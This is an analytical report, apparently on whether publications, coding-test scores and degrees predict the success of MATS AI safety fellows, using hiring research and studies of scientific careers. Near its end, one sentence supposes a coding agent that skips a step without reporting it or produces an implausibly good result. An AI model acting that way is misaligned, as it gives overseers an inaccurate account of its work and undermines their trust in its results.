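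In 2022, Sackett and his colleagues accepted that reasoning and the formulas, but objected to the values of u. Calculating u requires the spread of scores among applicants, which few studies report. Those that do have usually tested applicants, often in order to choose among them, which restricts the range a good deal. But about 80% of hiring studies test people who already have the job. Their employers hired them on some other basis, such as an interview, which restricts the range of test scores much less. Sackett and his colleagues calculated that if the hiring method has a correlation of 0.5 or less with the test, and the employer hires more than a tenth of applicants, the spread of test scores among those hired is at least 90% of the spread among applicants.

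Earlier researchers had nevertheless applied the large values of u to every study. One European analysis had values for 20 of its 120 studies, averaging 1.61. It used them to correct all 120, although 78% had tested current employees. This correction and the one for reliability together raised the average correlation for cognitive tests from 0.29 to 0.62.

After removing corrections they considered unjustified, Sackett and his co-authors estimated the correlation between cognitive test scores and job performance at 0.31. Structured interviews, in which every candidate gets the same planned questions, became the strongest predictor, at 0.42. A later analysis, *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023), estimated the correlation for cognitive tests at 0.22 in data from this century.

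Critics replied that not correcting is also a choice, and often a bad one. Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, called the new advice too sweeping. They cited evidence that range restriction is much stronger for cognitive tests than for personality tests, and pointed out that missing data on applicants doesn't mean no restriction took place. Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, called the new ranking of methods "flawed and misleading". One reason was that a method may rank low only because its scores were more restricted. The same could happen at MATS, where a coding test that streams used to choose fellows could look worse than an equally good signal that nobody looked at.

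Schoen (2023), in *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions*, took the opposite view and called the use of corrected figures in selection "a dubious practice".

In *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"*, Sackett and his co-authors said they do favor correcting for range restriction when the necessary information exists. They also pointed to an older analysis of cognitive tests. The average correlation with performance was 0.34 in studies of current employees, 0.30 when applicants took a test that the employer didn't use, and 0.26 when the employer did use it. One would expect this pattern if using a test restricts the range of its scores, though the gap between 0.30 and 0.26 is modest.

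Sackett's side seems to have the better argument about old hiring studies, because a large correction needs better evidence than a number taken from a different kind of study. But MATS's figures should still be corrected, because MATS used its coding test to choose fellows, and the reply accepts that restriction can be substantial in such cases. If a program adds up three signals that correlate at 0.25 with one another, each signal correlates at 0.71 with the total. Selecting the top 5% on that total would give each signal a u of about 1.3, which is far below 2.5 but enough to matter.

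MATS also has scores for its whole applicant pool, which most of the hiring studies lacked. But MATS applicants must clear several hurdles in turn, and Oh et al. note that the usual formulas don't directly apply to that kind of selection.

### What corrections can and cannot rescue

Corrections are most useful when a signal has a small positive correlation that recurs across cohorts. A correlation that is consistently 0.15 or 0.20 among those admitted may well be 0.25 or 0.30 among applicants, and a program that treats it as nearly zero will discard useful information.

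Correcting for noisy ratings and a narrow range of scores makes much less difference for the coding test. Across the three MATS cohorts, its average correlation with mentor ratings is about −0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.23 to 0.05. Even the top of that interval rises only to about 0.18 after generous corrections, with a reliability of 0.52 and a u of 2.5, so these two problems can't be hiding a strong predictor. Collider bias still could be, because it can hide or reverse a positive effect. Checking for it would require comparing fellows who were similar in everything else the streams considered.

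A correction also cannot show how rejected applicants would have done. It assumes that the line fitted to the fellows' data holds for people with much lower scores, for whom there is no outcome data. A program could test that assumption by admitting a few applicants with weak coding scores and strong research, then seeing how they do.

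## Prior publications and research experience

The direct evidence within AI safety that past publication predicts later publication comes from MATS, which used application features to predict which fellows would have at least one publication after the program. MATS reports AUCs between 0.72 and 0.78 in four cohorts. In MATS 8.0 and 9.0, the publication-record score, one of the four scores that MATS's reviewers gave, contributed most to the predictions. MATS called this score its most consistent signal and recommended keeping it.

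The AUCs are much weaker evidence than they look, because MATS tested each model on the same fellows it had used to build it. If 21 fellows each rolled nine dice and 10 of them later published, the publishers would, by luck, have rolled a bit higher on some dice and a bit lower on others. A regression could give the first set of dice positive weights and the second set negative weights, and the weighted total would separate publishers from non-publishers rather well. On a new group of fellows, the same weights would do no better than guessing.

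Luck can do this more easily when there are many features and few fellows. MATS used five features for 6.0 and 7.0: the coding score, level of education, and counts of background items at three levels of experience. For 8.0 and 9.0 it added the four reviewer scores, for a total of nine. The last column below is a rough estimate of the AUC that features unrelated to publishing would typically produce in groups of these sizes, assuming the models' scores follow a bell curve.

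| Cohort | Fellows | Published | Features | Reported AUC | AUC expected from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 42 | 26 | 5 | 0.72 | about 0.69 |
| 7.0 | 26 | 18 | 5 | 0.76 | about 0.76 |
| 8.0 | 21 | 10 | 9 | 0.78 | about 0.88 |
| 9.0 | 87 | 13 | 9 | 0.75 | about 0.74 |

The reported figures are about what noise would give, and the figure for 8.0 is lower. They don't rule out a modest effect, but they are hardly evidence for one. MATS's confidence intervals all stay above 0.5, but they come from the same fellows and so have the same problem. MATS warns that its AUCs are probably optimistic. It could run a better test with data it already has by fitting the model to 8.0 and scoring it on 9.0, since both cohorts have the same nine features.

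The numbers of fellows in the table almost exactly match the numbers who attended only the main program, so these models also leave out fellows who went on to an extension, who published far more often. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* says that the analysis filled in missing features with averages, because dropping incomplete records would have removed most fellows from three of the four cohorts. A fellow with a missing coding score therefore counts as an average coder. However, the page on publications says that the analysis dropped incomplete records.

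The evidence for the publication-record score is slightly stronger, because the score ranked first in both MATS 8.0 and 9.0. If all nine features were noise, the top feature in 8.0 would rank first again in 9.0 about one time in nine. MATS also says that the score predicts mentors' ratings, but its detailed analysis of those ratings highlights research independence instead and concludes that no feature is a strong predictor in every cohort.

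Using past papers to predict later ones is also partly circular. Someone who likes writing papers, or needs them for an academic career, will tend to publish both before and after the program. An engineer who builds safety tools may publish nothing before or after. The score would then predict publication even if both fellows did equally useful research. Papers already under way at admission could strengthen the link. MATS counts a fellow as a publisher if its tracker lists at least one publication, and its definition doesn't mention checking when the work began. This matters most for 9.0, whose fellows had only just finished the program.

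### What early papers predict

Studies of scientific careers have far more data, though none of them follow AI safety researchers. *Predicting Publication Success for Biologists* (Laurance et al., 2013) covers 182 academics in biology and environmental science on four continents. It counts how many papers each person had published by the year of their doctorate and how many they published over the next ten years, a number that ranged from 0 to 87.

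Early papers were the best of the five predictors the researchers tried, but still a weak one. On their own, they accounted for 8.4% of the deviance, a figure similar to R² that corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.29. The researchers' preferred model, which also included whether English was someone's first language, accounted for 13.2%. Unlike MATS, they then repeatedly fitted the model to 90% of the sample and predicted the other 10%. The R² was still 0.14, but the average prediction error was 88%.

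When the researchers used the number of papers published up to three years after the doctorate to predict output in years four to ten, the share rose from 8.4% to 29%. Some MATS applicants have doctorates and long publication lists, but the 8.4% figure is probably the better guide for the many who are undergraduates or PhD students.

As Laurance and colleagues acknowledge, their sample included only biologists who had secured long-term academic jobs. It excluded those who published little and left the field, which restricts the range and may weaken the correlation. Bruna (2014), in *On identifying rising stars in ecology*, noted that Laurance and colleagues also didn't account for where people worked or how much of their job was research, which could inflate the correlation. At his own university, the University of Florida, the research share of a job ranges from 10% to 100%. If early papers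 help people get research-heavy jobs, those people will go on to publish more even if they are no better at research.

The largest study of a field close to AI safety is *Individual and gender inequality in computer science* (2023), which covers people who started publishing between 1970 and 2000. It uses the first three years of a career to predict how many more citations someone will gain by year 15, with 292,443 observations. Early productivity and early citations predicted later citations about equally well. A paper in a top venue was also associated with later success, but less strongly once the model included senior co-authors. An applicant's paper at a leading machine learning conference may therefore partly reflect the help of an experienced collaborator.

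Prior publications and citations are weaker predictors when the outcome is something other than papers and citations. *Prediction of junior faculty success in biomedical research* compared new faculty at the University of Nevada, Reno, who later succeeded by the study's standard with those who failed, and found no significant difference in their citation records at the start. Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues found that among people who train as both doctors and scientists, publications during the PhD didn't predict who ended up in a research-oriented workplace.

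### Why forecasts of the h-index look so accurate

Some forecasts of scientific success report much higher numbers. In the best known, published in *Nature* in 2012, Acuna, Allesina and Kording predicted the h-index, the largest number h such that a scientist has h papers with at least h citations each. Their data covered 3,085 neuroscientists, 151 evolutionary biologists and 57 researchers who work on fruit flies (Jeang, *A measure of success*, 2012). The formula used a scientist's current h-index, number of papers, years since the first paper, number of different journals published in, and number of papers in prestigious journals. For neuroscientists, it predicted the h-index five years ahead with an R² of 0.67. Northwestern University's *Predicting the Future Success of Scientists* (2012) describes the formula as more than twice as accurate as the h-index alone and compares it with the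 instincts of hiring committees.

An R² of 0.67, or a correlation of about 0.82, would be extraordinary in most research on selection, but it is less impressive here because the h-index can't fall. Someone with an h-index of 20 today will have at least 20 in five years, even if she never works again, so a forecast of her future h-index largely reflects her present one.

Penner, Pan and colleagues (2013), in *On the Predictability of Future Impact in Science*, worked out how large this effect is. Suppose that everyone's h-index rises each year by a random amount, drawn from the same distribution for all scientists, so that past success has no bearing on what comes next. A scientist's total after eight years still includes her total after three, so the two totals are correlated. The correlation between the h-index after t years and the h-index Δt years later is:

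correlation = √(t / (t + Δt))

For scientists three years into their careers, the correlation between their current h-index and their h-index five years later is √(3/8), or 0.61, which gives an R² of 0.38. At 15 years, the correlation is √(15/20), or 0.87, and the R² is 0.75. A model could score this well without predicting whose future work will be better. The formula also explains why such models do worse for younger scientists, who have accumulated a smaller share of their later h-index.

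Penner and colleagues then checked this with 762 real careers in physics, biology and mathematics. They built artificial careers by drawing each year's rise in the h-index at random from the physicists' records, and a simple model predicted these careers better than the full model predicted the real ones. They also shuffled each year's papers among the researchers, so that everyone had the same chance of a hit, and the R² was still high. The R² dropped sharply when they predicted the rise in the h-index instead of the total, and it was lowest for relatively young scientists. Dong, Johnson and Chawla (2016), in *Can Scientific Impact Be Predicted?*, later reported an R² of 0.92 for the h-index five years ahead, but they also predicted the total rather than the rise.

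Even totals are hard to predict for early-career researchers. In *The case for caution in predicting scientists' future impact* (2013), Penner's team applied the *Nature* formula to 100 assistant professors from 50 leading American physics departments. The formula predicted fairly well when they pooled all career stages, but poorly when they used only the first few years after a researcher's first paper. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review, calls predictive reliability for early-career researchers "nearly nonexistent".

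People who select fellows care about the papers applicants have yet to write. *Predicting Scholars' Scientific Impact* (Mazloumian, 2012) found that ten measures of a scientist's record predicted future citations to past papers well, but hardly predicted citations to future papers. Penner and colleagues were slightly more optimistic. They found a low but statistically significant correlation when they compared papers from consecutive five-year periods of prominent physicists' careers. They suggest that the results differ because their physicists were all established, while other samples include people who did little and left.

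### Stable ability and luck

Scientists may differ considerably in ability even if forecasts of their success are weak. *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016) studied 2,887 physicists along with scientists in other fields. It found that a scientist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be their first, their last or any in between. Shuffling the order of papers within each career made no detectable difference. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) found the same pattern in a wider population of scientists, but not among faculty when their careers were aligned by the year they got tenure.

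To explain the pattern, Sinatra and colleagues proposed a simple model:

citations after ten years = Q × p

Here p is the potential of the project, which is a matter of luck and has the same distribution for everyone. Q is specific to the scientist and stays constant. A scientist with a Q of 2 gets twice as many citations from a given project as one with a Q of 1. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) later modified the model to describe how impact changes within a career, but kept the differences between people.

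Luck accounts for most of the variation between single papers by different people. On a logarithmic scale, where the two factors are added together, the variance is 0.93 for luck (p) and 0.21 for Q, so Q accounts for 0.21 / 1.14, or 18%, of the variation. Averaging over several papers cancels out some of the luck, so a longer record is more informative about Q. The table is calculated from those two variances.

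| Papers on record | Share of variation in the average due to Q | Correlation with the next paper's citations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 0.18 |
| 3 | 40% | 0.27 |
| 10 | 69% | 0.36 |
| 20 | 82% | 0.39 |

If the model is right, an applicant's single paper is a weak predictor of her next one, although researchers do differ in lasting ways. Even perfect knowledge of Q would give a correlation of only 0.43 with the next paper. Laurance's results for biologists fit the model, since their publication records became much more useful predictors after a few extra years.

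A program also doesn't have the data that the table assumes. The model uses citations ten years after publication, and most applicants' papers are a year or two old. The program can count an applicant's papers, but that is a poor substitute for citations, because the model's estimates imply a correlation of about 0.34 between Q and the number of papers someone writes, on a logarithmic scale.

Dividing credit among co-authors may make publication records a better signal of later success. *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation* tested how well rankings by various measures matched rankings by scientific awards five years later. The rank correlation (τ) for the ordinary h-index fell from 0.32 in 2004 to 0.24 in 2014, while for a version that splits credit between authors it fell only from 0.36 to 0.33. These figures cover the whole careers of established scientists,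 but the lesson probably carries over to application forms that ask for publications, so it is worth asking what the applicant did on each one.

### Ability, opportunity and cumulative advantage

Three things could produce a correlation between early papers and later ones. Suppose Maya has two papers when she applies and Tom has none. Maya may be the better researcher, or she may have had an opportunity Tom lacked, such as a supervisor with a project ready to go. She may also benefit from cumulative advantage, in which early success brings later success. Her papers get her into a good lab, where she writes more, and other scientists cite her because they have heard of her.

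Sinatra and colleagues interpret Q as ability, but *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (Simkin, 2021) showed that cumulative advantage can create much the same pattern. Talent plays no role in Simkin's simulation. A thousand scientists publish 25 papers each, and the first citations go to papers at random. After that, most new citations copy old ones, and a citation is more likely to be copied if the cited scientist already has many. Scientists who were lucky at the start therefore gain citations on all their papers. In more than half of the runs, at least one scientist had three or more of the 25 most-cited papers. If every paper's success were independent, that would happen about 0.2% of the time.

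The assumption about copying has some support. Simkin's earlier work on identical misprints in reference lists suggested that scientists copy about 80% of citations from other papers. A made-up reference in a publisher's template received 400 citations from authors who forgot to delete it. But Simkin doesn't think citations are pure chance. Six of 22 winners of the Abel Prize in mathematics appear on a list of highly cited scientists that includes under 1% of mathematicians. His result is best read as a warning that we can't distinguish talent from fame using a stable Q inferred from citations alone.

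*Achieving competitive advantage in academia through early career coauthorship with top scientists* (Li, Aste and colleagues, 2019) comes closer to isolating the effect of opportunity. The study followed 22,601 scientists in cell biology, chemistry, physics and neuroscience whose careers lasted at least 20 years. Some had co-authored a paper in their first three years with a scientist in the top 5% by citations. Among scientists who weren't in the top tenth for institutional prestige, early papers or early citations, 27.2% of those with such a co-author were in the top 5% themselves by year 20, compared with 15.7% of those without. For scientists in the top tenth on all three measures, having a top-cited co-author made no difference, and more than 75% reached the top 5% with or without one.

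The researchers also paired scientists who had similar early records, but only one in each pair had worked with a top scientist. All of them had at most 10 citations after three years. The scientists with a top co-author received between 15% (in neuroscience) and 38% (in physics) more citations for papers published from year four onward.

This is good evidence that an early record reflects more than ability, because people with nearly identical records later did quite differently depending on whom they had worked with. It is weaker evidence that the famous co-author caused the difference. Top scientists choose whom they work with, and may notice promise that three years of publications don't show. Those who had a top co-author early also had more top co-authors later, so part of their citation advantage may come from those later collaborators' names. The same doubt applies to the senior co-authors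 in the computer science study.

Committees that reward publications can sustain a cycle in which papers bring money, which then pays for more papers. Gouveia, Silva and Amancio (2026), in *Auditing automated research assessment*, trained models on the CVs of Brazilian computer scientists who held research productivity grants. The best model identified holders of the top grant level with an AUC of 0.97 when tested on researchers who weren't in the training data. Publication measures were among the most useful features, while registered software and patents made no detectable difference, perhaps because researchers often leave them off their CVs. The high AUC reflects how grants go to people with long records. It shows how papers can bring money, but not that the people who received the grants did better research afterward.

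None of these studies separates the explanations cleanly. That would take something close to an experiment, such as choosing at random which of several equally good candidates get an early research opportunity. MATS could more easily check whether publications predict later work among applicants who had similar chances to publish, such as PhD students in the same year at similar universities. The link should hold within such groups if publications reflect ability, and if it disappears, it was probably mostly due to opportunity.

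The answer affects whom a program should admit, because the applicant most likely to succeed isn't always the one who would gain most. If Maya's papers mainly show that she had a supervisor and Tom didn't, Tom may gain more, because the program provides a supervisor. Li and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since famous co-authors seemed to help people with ordinary records but not those who already had many advantages. Until the evidence improves, it seems reasonable to count a strong paper in an applicant's favor, but to infer almost nothing from the lack of one if the applicant has had little chance to write one.

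Research experience that hasn't led to a paper is harder to assess. Publication databases don't record it, so in studies based on them, a year of careful work on a failed project looks the same as a year of doing nothing. This gap matters because MATS's composite score gives half its weight to research skills.

### Papers produced with AI

Most of the careers in these studies began before 2000, when a paper was fairly solid evidence that at least one of its authors could do the analysis and write it up. AI systems can now do much of that work, so a paper is weaker evidence that its author can code an experiment or write clearly, and the number of papers is weaker evidence of persistence.

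How much this matters for selection depends on whom the tools help most. If they doubled everyone's output, the ranking of applicants wouldn't change. If they help weaker researchers more, publication records will become more alike and will predict less. If the main difference is who can afford the best models and enough computing power, papers will reflect opportunity even more than they used to. There is little direct evidence on which of these is happening.

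MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* describes running applicants' written answers for cohort 10.0 through Pangram, a tool that estimates how much of a text an AI wrote. The overview of the collection says that the process was implicitly penalizing applicants with high Pangram scores, and MATS recommended an explicit policy. These scores don't show how much an AI contributed to an applicant's papers, because an applicant can write the form herself and attach a paper that an AI mostly produced, or the reverse.

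It is harder to judge from a finished paper whether an applicant can choose a worthwhile question, notice that a result is wrong and decide what to try next. These skills may now account for more of the difference between researchers. A program can ask about them directly by having applicants explain why they ran each experiment and what they would do differently. MATS tried to measure something similar with its test of research taste for cohort 11.0, but it will be a while before anyone knows whether the test predicts better research.

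## Coding tests and engineering ability

In three cohorts at MATS, coding test scores didn't predict how well fellows did, even though many fellows spend much of their time running experiments in code. Coding tests do avoid some of the problems with publication records, because everyone gets the same kind of task and nobody needs a well-connected supervisor to do well on it.

### The test MATS used

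MATS used the same CodeSignal test, the Industry Coding Assessment, for cohorts 7.0 to 9.0. CodeSignal's *What are the Industry Coding Assessment ICA rules* describes a single project with four levels and a 90-minute limit. Scores run from 200 to 600 and rise as candidates complete more of the project. Only people who submit nothing get 200. Candidates can take the test twice in 180 days.

CodeSignal's *Industry Coding Skills Evaluation Framework* (2021) includes a sample project, a simplified file-hosting service. At level 1, the candidate writes functions to upload a file, look up its size and copy it. Level 2 adds a search that lists the ten largest files whose names begin with given letters. At level 3, files can expire after a set time. Level 4 requires a function that restores the whole service to an earlier state. A candidate who stored only the current state of each file has no history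 to restore and needs to rewrite earlier code.

CodeSignal's test is closer to ordinary software work than to the algorithm puzzles many companies use in interviews, because its design excludes complex algorithms. Speed matters a great deal, though. The finished project is only 110 to 160 lines long, but CodeSignal's suggested times for the four levels total 90 to 165 minutes, so even a fast candidate would need the whole session. The test also excludes third-party libraries, which machine learning researchers use constantly.

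For cohort 10.0, MATS switched to a custom version about a chatbot service, so those scores aren't directly comparable with earlier ones.

### What the scores predicted

MATS compared the scores with admission decisions, then with mentors' average ratings of the fellows.

| Cohort | Applicants with a score | Admitted | AUC for admission (95% interval) | Fellows with a score and a rating | Correlation with ratings (ρ) |
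|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 499 | 60 | 0.71 (0.63 to 0.78) | 57 | −0.11 |
| 8.0 | 894 | 72 | 0.70 (0.63 to 0.76) | 70 | −0.18 |
| 9.0 | 924 | 117 | 0.78 (0.74 to 0.82) | 71 | 0.02 |

The AUCs may slightly overstate how well coding skill predicts rejection. MATS recorded a 0 for anyone flagged for cheating, while the lowest real score is 200. This puts rejected cheaters at the bottom of the ranking, which raises the AUCs. MATS doesn't report how many there were.

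MATS did not pool the three correlations with ratings, but Fisher's method makes that simple. It first converts each correlation r into a number z whose random error depends only on the number of people:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with variance 1 / (n − 3)

The three z values are −0.106, −0.186 and 0.022, and their weights (n − 3) are 54, 67 and 68. The weighted average is −0.088, with a standard error of 1/√189, or 0.073. Converting back to a correlation gives the average of −0.09 mentioned earlier, with a 95% interval from −0.23 to 0.05. The cohorts differ no more than would be expected by chance.

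The same calculation is more informative for the four separate ratings. The last two columns below are new calculations from MATS's figures and assume each rating covers the same fellows as the average.

| Mentors' rating of | 7.0 | 8.0 | 9.0 | Pooled | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain skill | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.08 | −0.03 | −0.17 to 0.11 |
| Research execution | −0.09 | −0.08 | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.21 to 0.07 |
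| AI safety knowledge | −0.18 | −0.33 | 0.05 | −0.15 | −0.29 to −0.01 |
| Mission alignment | −0.29 | −0.33 | −0.14 | −0.25 | −0.38 to −0.11 |

MATS describes these correlations as small and inconsistent. That is a fair description of the two technical ratings, but the correlation with mission alignment is negative in all three cohorts, and the pooled correlation is unlikely to be chance, even considering that four ratings were checked. Mentors rated the technical work of fellows with higher coding scores about the same as everyone else's, but seem to have considered those fellows somewhat less committed to reducing AI risk.

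Among 676 empirical applicants in cohort 10.0, the coding score had an AUC of 0.61 for predicting who was ranked, according to MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*. Adding it to the composite score raised that score's AUC by only 0.01, well within the margin of error.

MATS also compared the 14 applicants who had advanced because of top coding scores with the 14 lowest-scoring applicants who had advanced in the normal way. Streams ranked five of the strong coders and none of the other group. MATS concluded that the coding route "added clear value", but the strong coders also had much higher composite scores. They averaged 2.55, slightly above the average for everyone at that stage, while the other group averaged 0.06. A fairer comparison is with all empirical applicants at that stage, of whom streams ranked 19%. The rate for the strong coders was 36%, with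 an interval from 16% to 61%, so they may have done no better than average.

### Why the scores didn't predict ratings

The pooled result all but rules out a strong linear relationship between scores on this test and mentors' ratings of fellows. Coding ability could still matter for AI safety research in several ways that would leave the correlation near zero.

Coding skill might matter only up to a point. A fellow who can't write working code will struggle, but one who can may gain little from being faster. Ratings would then be flat across most scores and drop only at the lowest ones. If scores follow a bell curve, the AUCs imply that roughly a quarter of the fellows in 7.0 and 8.0, and a sixth in 9.0, scored below the median applicant. If those fellows had done badly, the correlation should have been positive. So any minimum is probably well below the median applicant's score, where there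 are too few fellows to detect it.

That argument would fail if streams accepted weaker coders because they had compensating strengths, as in the collider bias described earlier. Fellows with higher coding scores would then tend to be weaker in those other qualities. The mission alignment result fits this prediction.

We can work out how much compensation it would take to hide a useful test. The correlation between coding and ratings among fellows who are equal in some other quality is:

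adjusted correlation = (r_cm − r_cq × r_qm) / √((1 − r_cq²)(1 − r_qm²))

Here c is the coding score, q is the other quality and m is the mentors' rating. Suppose the other quality has a correlation of −0.3 with coding scores and 0.4 with ratings. Adjusting for it would change the observed correlation between coding scores and ratings from −0.09 to 0.03, so the test would still look useless. For the adjusted correlation to reach 0.3, the other quality's correlations with coding scores and ratings would have to be about −0.55 and 0.55. It would then account for 30% of the variation in ratings, about as much as all the application features MATS recorded for 8.0 and 9.0 combined.

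MATS made a similar adjustment in its own data by including its reviewers' four scores, and the coding score's contribution was still small or negative. This is evidence against the explanation that admitted applicants with low coding scores made up for them with other strengths the reviewers scored. But the technical execution score overlaps with coding, so holding it constant may remove part of what the test measures. MATS also has no record of what mentors saw in interviews, so it could not adjust for that.

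The link with mission alignment might also arise without selection, if experienced software engineers who are new to AI safety tend to score well on the test but know little about the field. MATS could check whether coding and motivation scores are negatively related among all the applicants its reviewers scored. If they are negatively related only among fellows, selection probably created the link.

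Another explanation is that the test measures the wrong kind of engineering. A CodeSignal candidate gets a full description of what to build, and automated checks show which parts work. A fellow whose model suddenly reaches 99% accuracy has to work out whether the result is real or she accidentally trained the model on the test questions. Speed at the first task may be a poor predictor of skill at the second. If so, the score should predict performance on other engineering tests better than it predicts mentors' ratings. The evidence is thin. In cohort 10.0, MATS found a correlation of 0.15 between the score and performance on a five-hour engineering take-home, but the interval includes zero.

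Mentors may also fail to reward good engineering because MATS doesn't ask them to rate it. Research execution is the closest of the four rating categories, and half of the average comes from safety knowledge and mission alignment. This can explain a weak correlation with the average, but it doesn't easily explain the −0.07 for research execution. If engineering made a large difference to how well fellows carried out their projects, it should affect their execution ratings, unless mentors judge execution mainly by the ideas behind it.

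Engineering ability may matter for some projects and not others. In cohort 10.0, MATS found that streams on AI control and oversight favored applicants with strong software engineering skills, while interpretability streams put more weight on mathematics and research skills. Pooling all streams could dilute a real effect in the first group. In the three earlier cohorts, 198 fellows have both a score and a rating, which may be enough to compare a few broad types of stream. A separate mentor rating for engineering would make future comparisons much easier.

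Finally, some applicants may have had help from AI. There are no figures on this for the CodeSignal test, but there are for cohort 10.0's research-taste test. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that MATS flagged 24 of the 393 test-takers for misusing AI. Those 24 averaged 64.2 points, almost exactly the same as the 55 people in the highest honest category, so a score alone couldn't have distinguished the two groups.

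Undetected AI help would put some people with ordinary skills at the top of the ranking and weaken the correlation between scores and ratings. There is no sign that scores became less predictive as AI improved between cohorts 7.0 and 9.0, since both the correlation with ratings and the AUC for admission were highest in 9.0. But with about 70 fellows per cohort, a moderate decline would be easy to miss. Cheating would also have to be very common to hide a strong relationship completely.

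The likeliest explanations seem to be that the test is too narrow and that weaker coders had strengths MATS didn't record.

### Coding tests in ordinary hiring

Research on hiring is more encouraging about tests that resemble the job. In a work sample, the candidate does part of the job, while a job-knowledge test covers the knowledge the job requires. Hudson's *The value of assessment tools in personnel selection* lists the estimates from Sackett and colleagues beside the older ones from 1998. The estimated correlation with job performance fell from 0.54 to 0.33 for work samples and from 0.48 to 0.40 for job-knowledge tests, but both are still among the five best methods.

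The figure of 0.33 is much higher than any result for the CodeSignal test at MATS. Part of the gap arises because the hiring estimates are corrected for unreliable ratings. With a rating reliability of 0.52, a corrected 0.33 corresponds to about 0.24 in the raw data, which is still far above 0.05, the top of the interval for MATS.

The rest of the gap may exist partly because the CodeSignal test samples the work of a different job. Sackett and colleagues concluded that the best methods tend to be job-specific, and they recommend analyzing the job before designing a test for it. CodeSignal built its test around the work of experienced software engineers. CodeSignal's *Industry Coding Framework Datasheet* describes the test as validated by subject experts and psychologists. Experts can judge whether a test resembles the job, but an employer has to follow the people it hires to learn whether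 high scorers do the job better.

Sackett and colleagues also caution that work samples and job-knowledge tests generally don't suit jobs where people learn the skills after they start. A fellowship is partly a training program, so this applies to at least some fellows. They add that people can improve on such tests with practice, which they consider an advantage because employers can tell candidates how to do better. MATS advises applicants to practice coding challenges if their stream uses a code screening. But a score then partly reflects how much time someone had to prepare.

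Romaniuk (2026), in *Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers*, notes that few studies have examined how employers apply the general findings on hiring to software interviews. He analyzed 945 public practice questions and found that most test knowledge that could plausibly be useful in an ordinary software project. But a relevant question can still fail to separate good engineers from average ones, and Romaniuk did not test whether answers predict job performance.

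The Centre for Effective Altruism, a nonprofit, examined whether résumés predicted which applicants for its software developer jobs would pass a trial task. Of 85 applicants, 35 did the task and eight passed. Years of experience, degrees and senior job titles didn't clearly distinguish those who passed, but the numbers were too small to say much. Only seven applicants had worked at one of the biggest technology companies, and the results were compatible with such a job cutting the odds of passing by 90% or multiplying them by 20. The analysis also didn't cover how anyone performed after being hired. At most, it suggests that a trial task gives an employer information that a résumé doesn't.

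### How AI coding agents change the signal

All the MATS ratings in the tables come from applicants who were tested on coding without AI. Much of the work is now done with AI. Coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and fix code with little supervision, can now build a small project like CodeSignal's in minutes. Anthropic reports that the number of code changes its staff merge each day has grown more than tenfold, which forced it to replace the system that tracks them.

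Anthropic's hiring shows how quickly a good test can stop working. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, Hume describes a take-home test he designed for engineers who make AI models run faster. Candidates had four hours to speed up a program on a simulated chip, and they could use AI. About 1,000 people completed it over a year and a half. Hume writes that the test "proved predictive", but his main evidence is that the top scorer in an early batch quickly did excellent work. He also reports that several of the team's best engineers were hired straight out of undergraduate degrees because of the test. These anecdotes are useful, but they don't show how low scorers would have done.

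By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have scored higher by handing the whole task to Anthropic's AI, Claude. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost all the humans. Hume wrote a harder version that started where Claude began to struggle, and cut the time limit to two hours. That version lasted several months, until Claude Opus 4.5 reached the passing score in under an hour and matched the best human score by the end of the second hour.

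Hume considered banning AI but decided against it, partly because a ban is hard to enforce and partly because engineers use AI on the job. He also considered requiring candidates to do much better than Claude does alone. But people spend about half of the two hours understanding the problem, while Claude is already working on it, so a candidate's best strategy might have been to let Claude work and watch.

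Hume's next attempt used a difficult problem from his real work, and Claude solved that too. He then settled on puzzles with a tiny, unusual set of programming instructions, which Opus 4.5 failed. Early scores matched the quality of candidates' past work, according to him, but the new test resembles the job much less. "Realism may be a luxury we no longer have," he writes. Newer models have come out since, and they may be able to solve the puzzles.

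Work samples are supposed to be useful because they resemble the job, but the parts of the job that fit into a two-hour test are often the parts AI does well. This makes the hiring research much harder to apply. According to Hume, the engineers on his team now spend their time on difficult debugging, designing systems, checking that results are correct and simplifying code that Claude wrote. He says these skills are hard to test objectively without a lot of time or shared background.

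Testing companies have responded by letting candidates use AI and watching how they do it. In one new CodeSignal format, candidates work out what a product needs to do, build it with a coding agent and explain their decisions to a human reviewer. About a third of CodeSignal's customers adopted some form of AI-assisted test during 2025. HackerRank's *July 2026 Release Notes* (2026) describe tools that let employers see how candidates plan a solution and work with AI. Neither company's announcement offers evidence that these formats predict job performance.

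For its empirical track, MATS looks for people who know Python "with and without AI coding tools" and can tell which experiments are worth running. However, its published rules ban applicants from using language models unless a test or form explicitly allows it, and MATS may disqualify people who break this rule.

It isn't clear whether these changes make unaided coding skill a better or worse signal. If agents write nearly all the code, being able to write 150 correct lines in 90 minutes should matter less. But someone who can do that may be better at noticing when an agent has skipped a step without reporting it or produced an implausibly good result. A program could test this by giving applicants two short tasks, one with an agent and one without, and comparing both scores with mentors' later ratings.

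## Degrees, grades and standardized tests

There is almost no direct evidence on whether degrees, grades or academic tests predict success in AI safety research. MATS included fellows' highest degree when it tried to predict mentors' ratings in cohorts 7.0, 8.0 and 9.0, but no feature, including degree, was a strong predictor in all three. In cohort 7.0, education, coding scores and three counts of background items together accounted for 7.7% of the variation in ratings, so education alone accounted for at most that much, and its correlation with ratings was no larger than 0.28. Five random features would typically account for about 9% in a group of 57 people. MATS also coded education only by level, so a doctorate in machine learning counted the same as one in an unrelated field.

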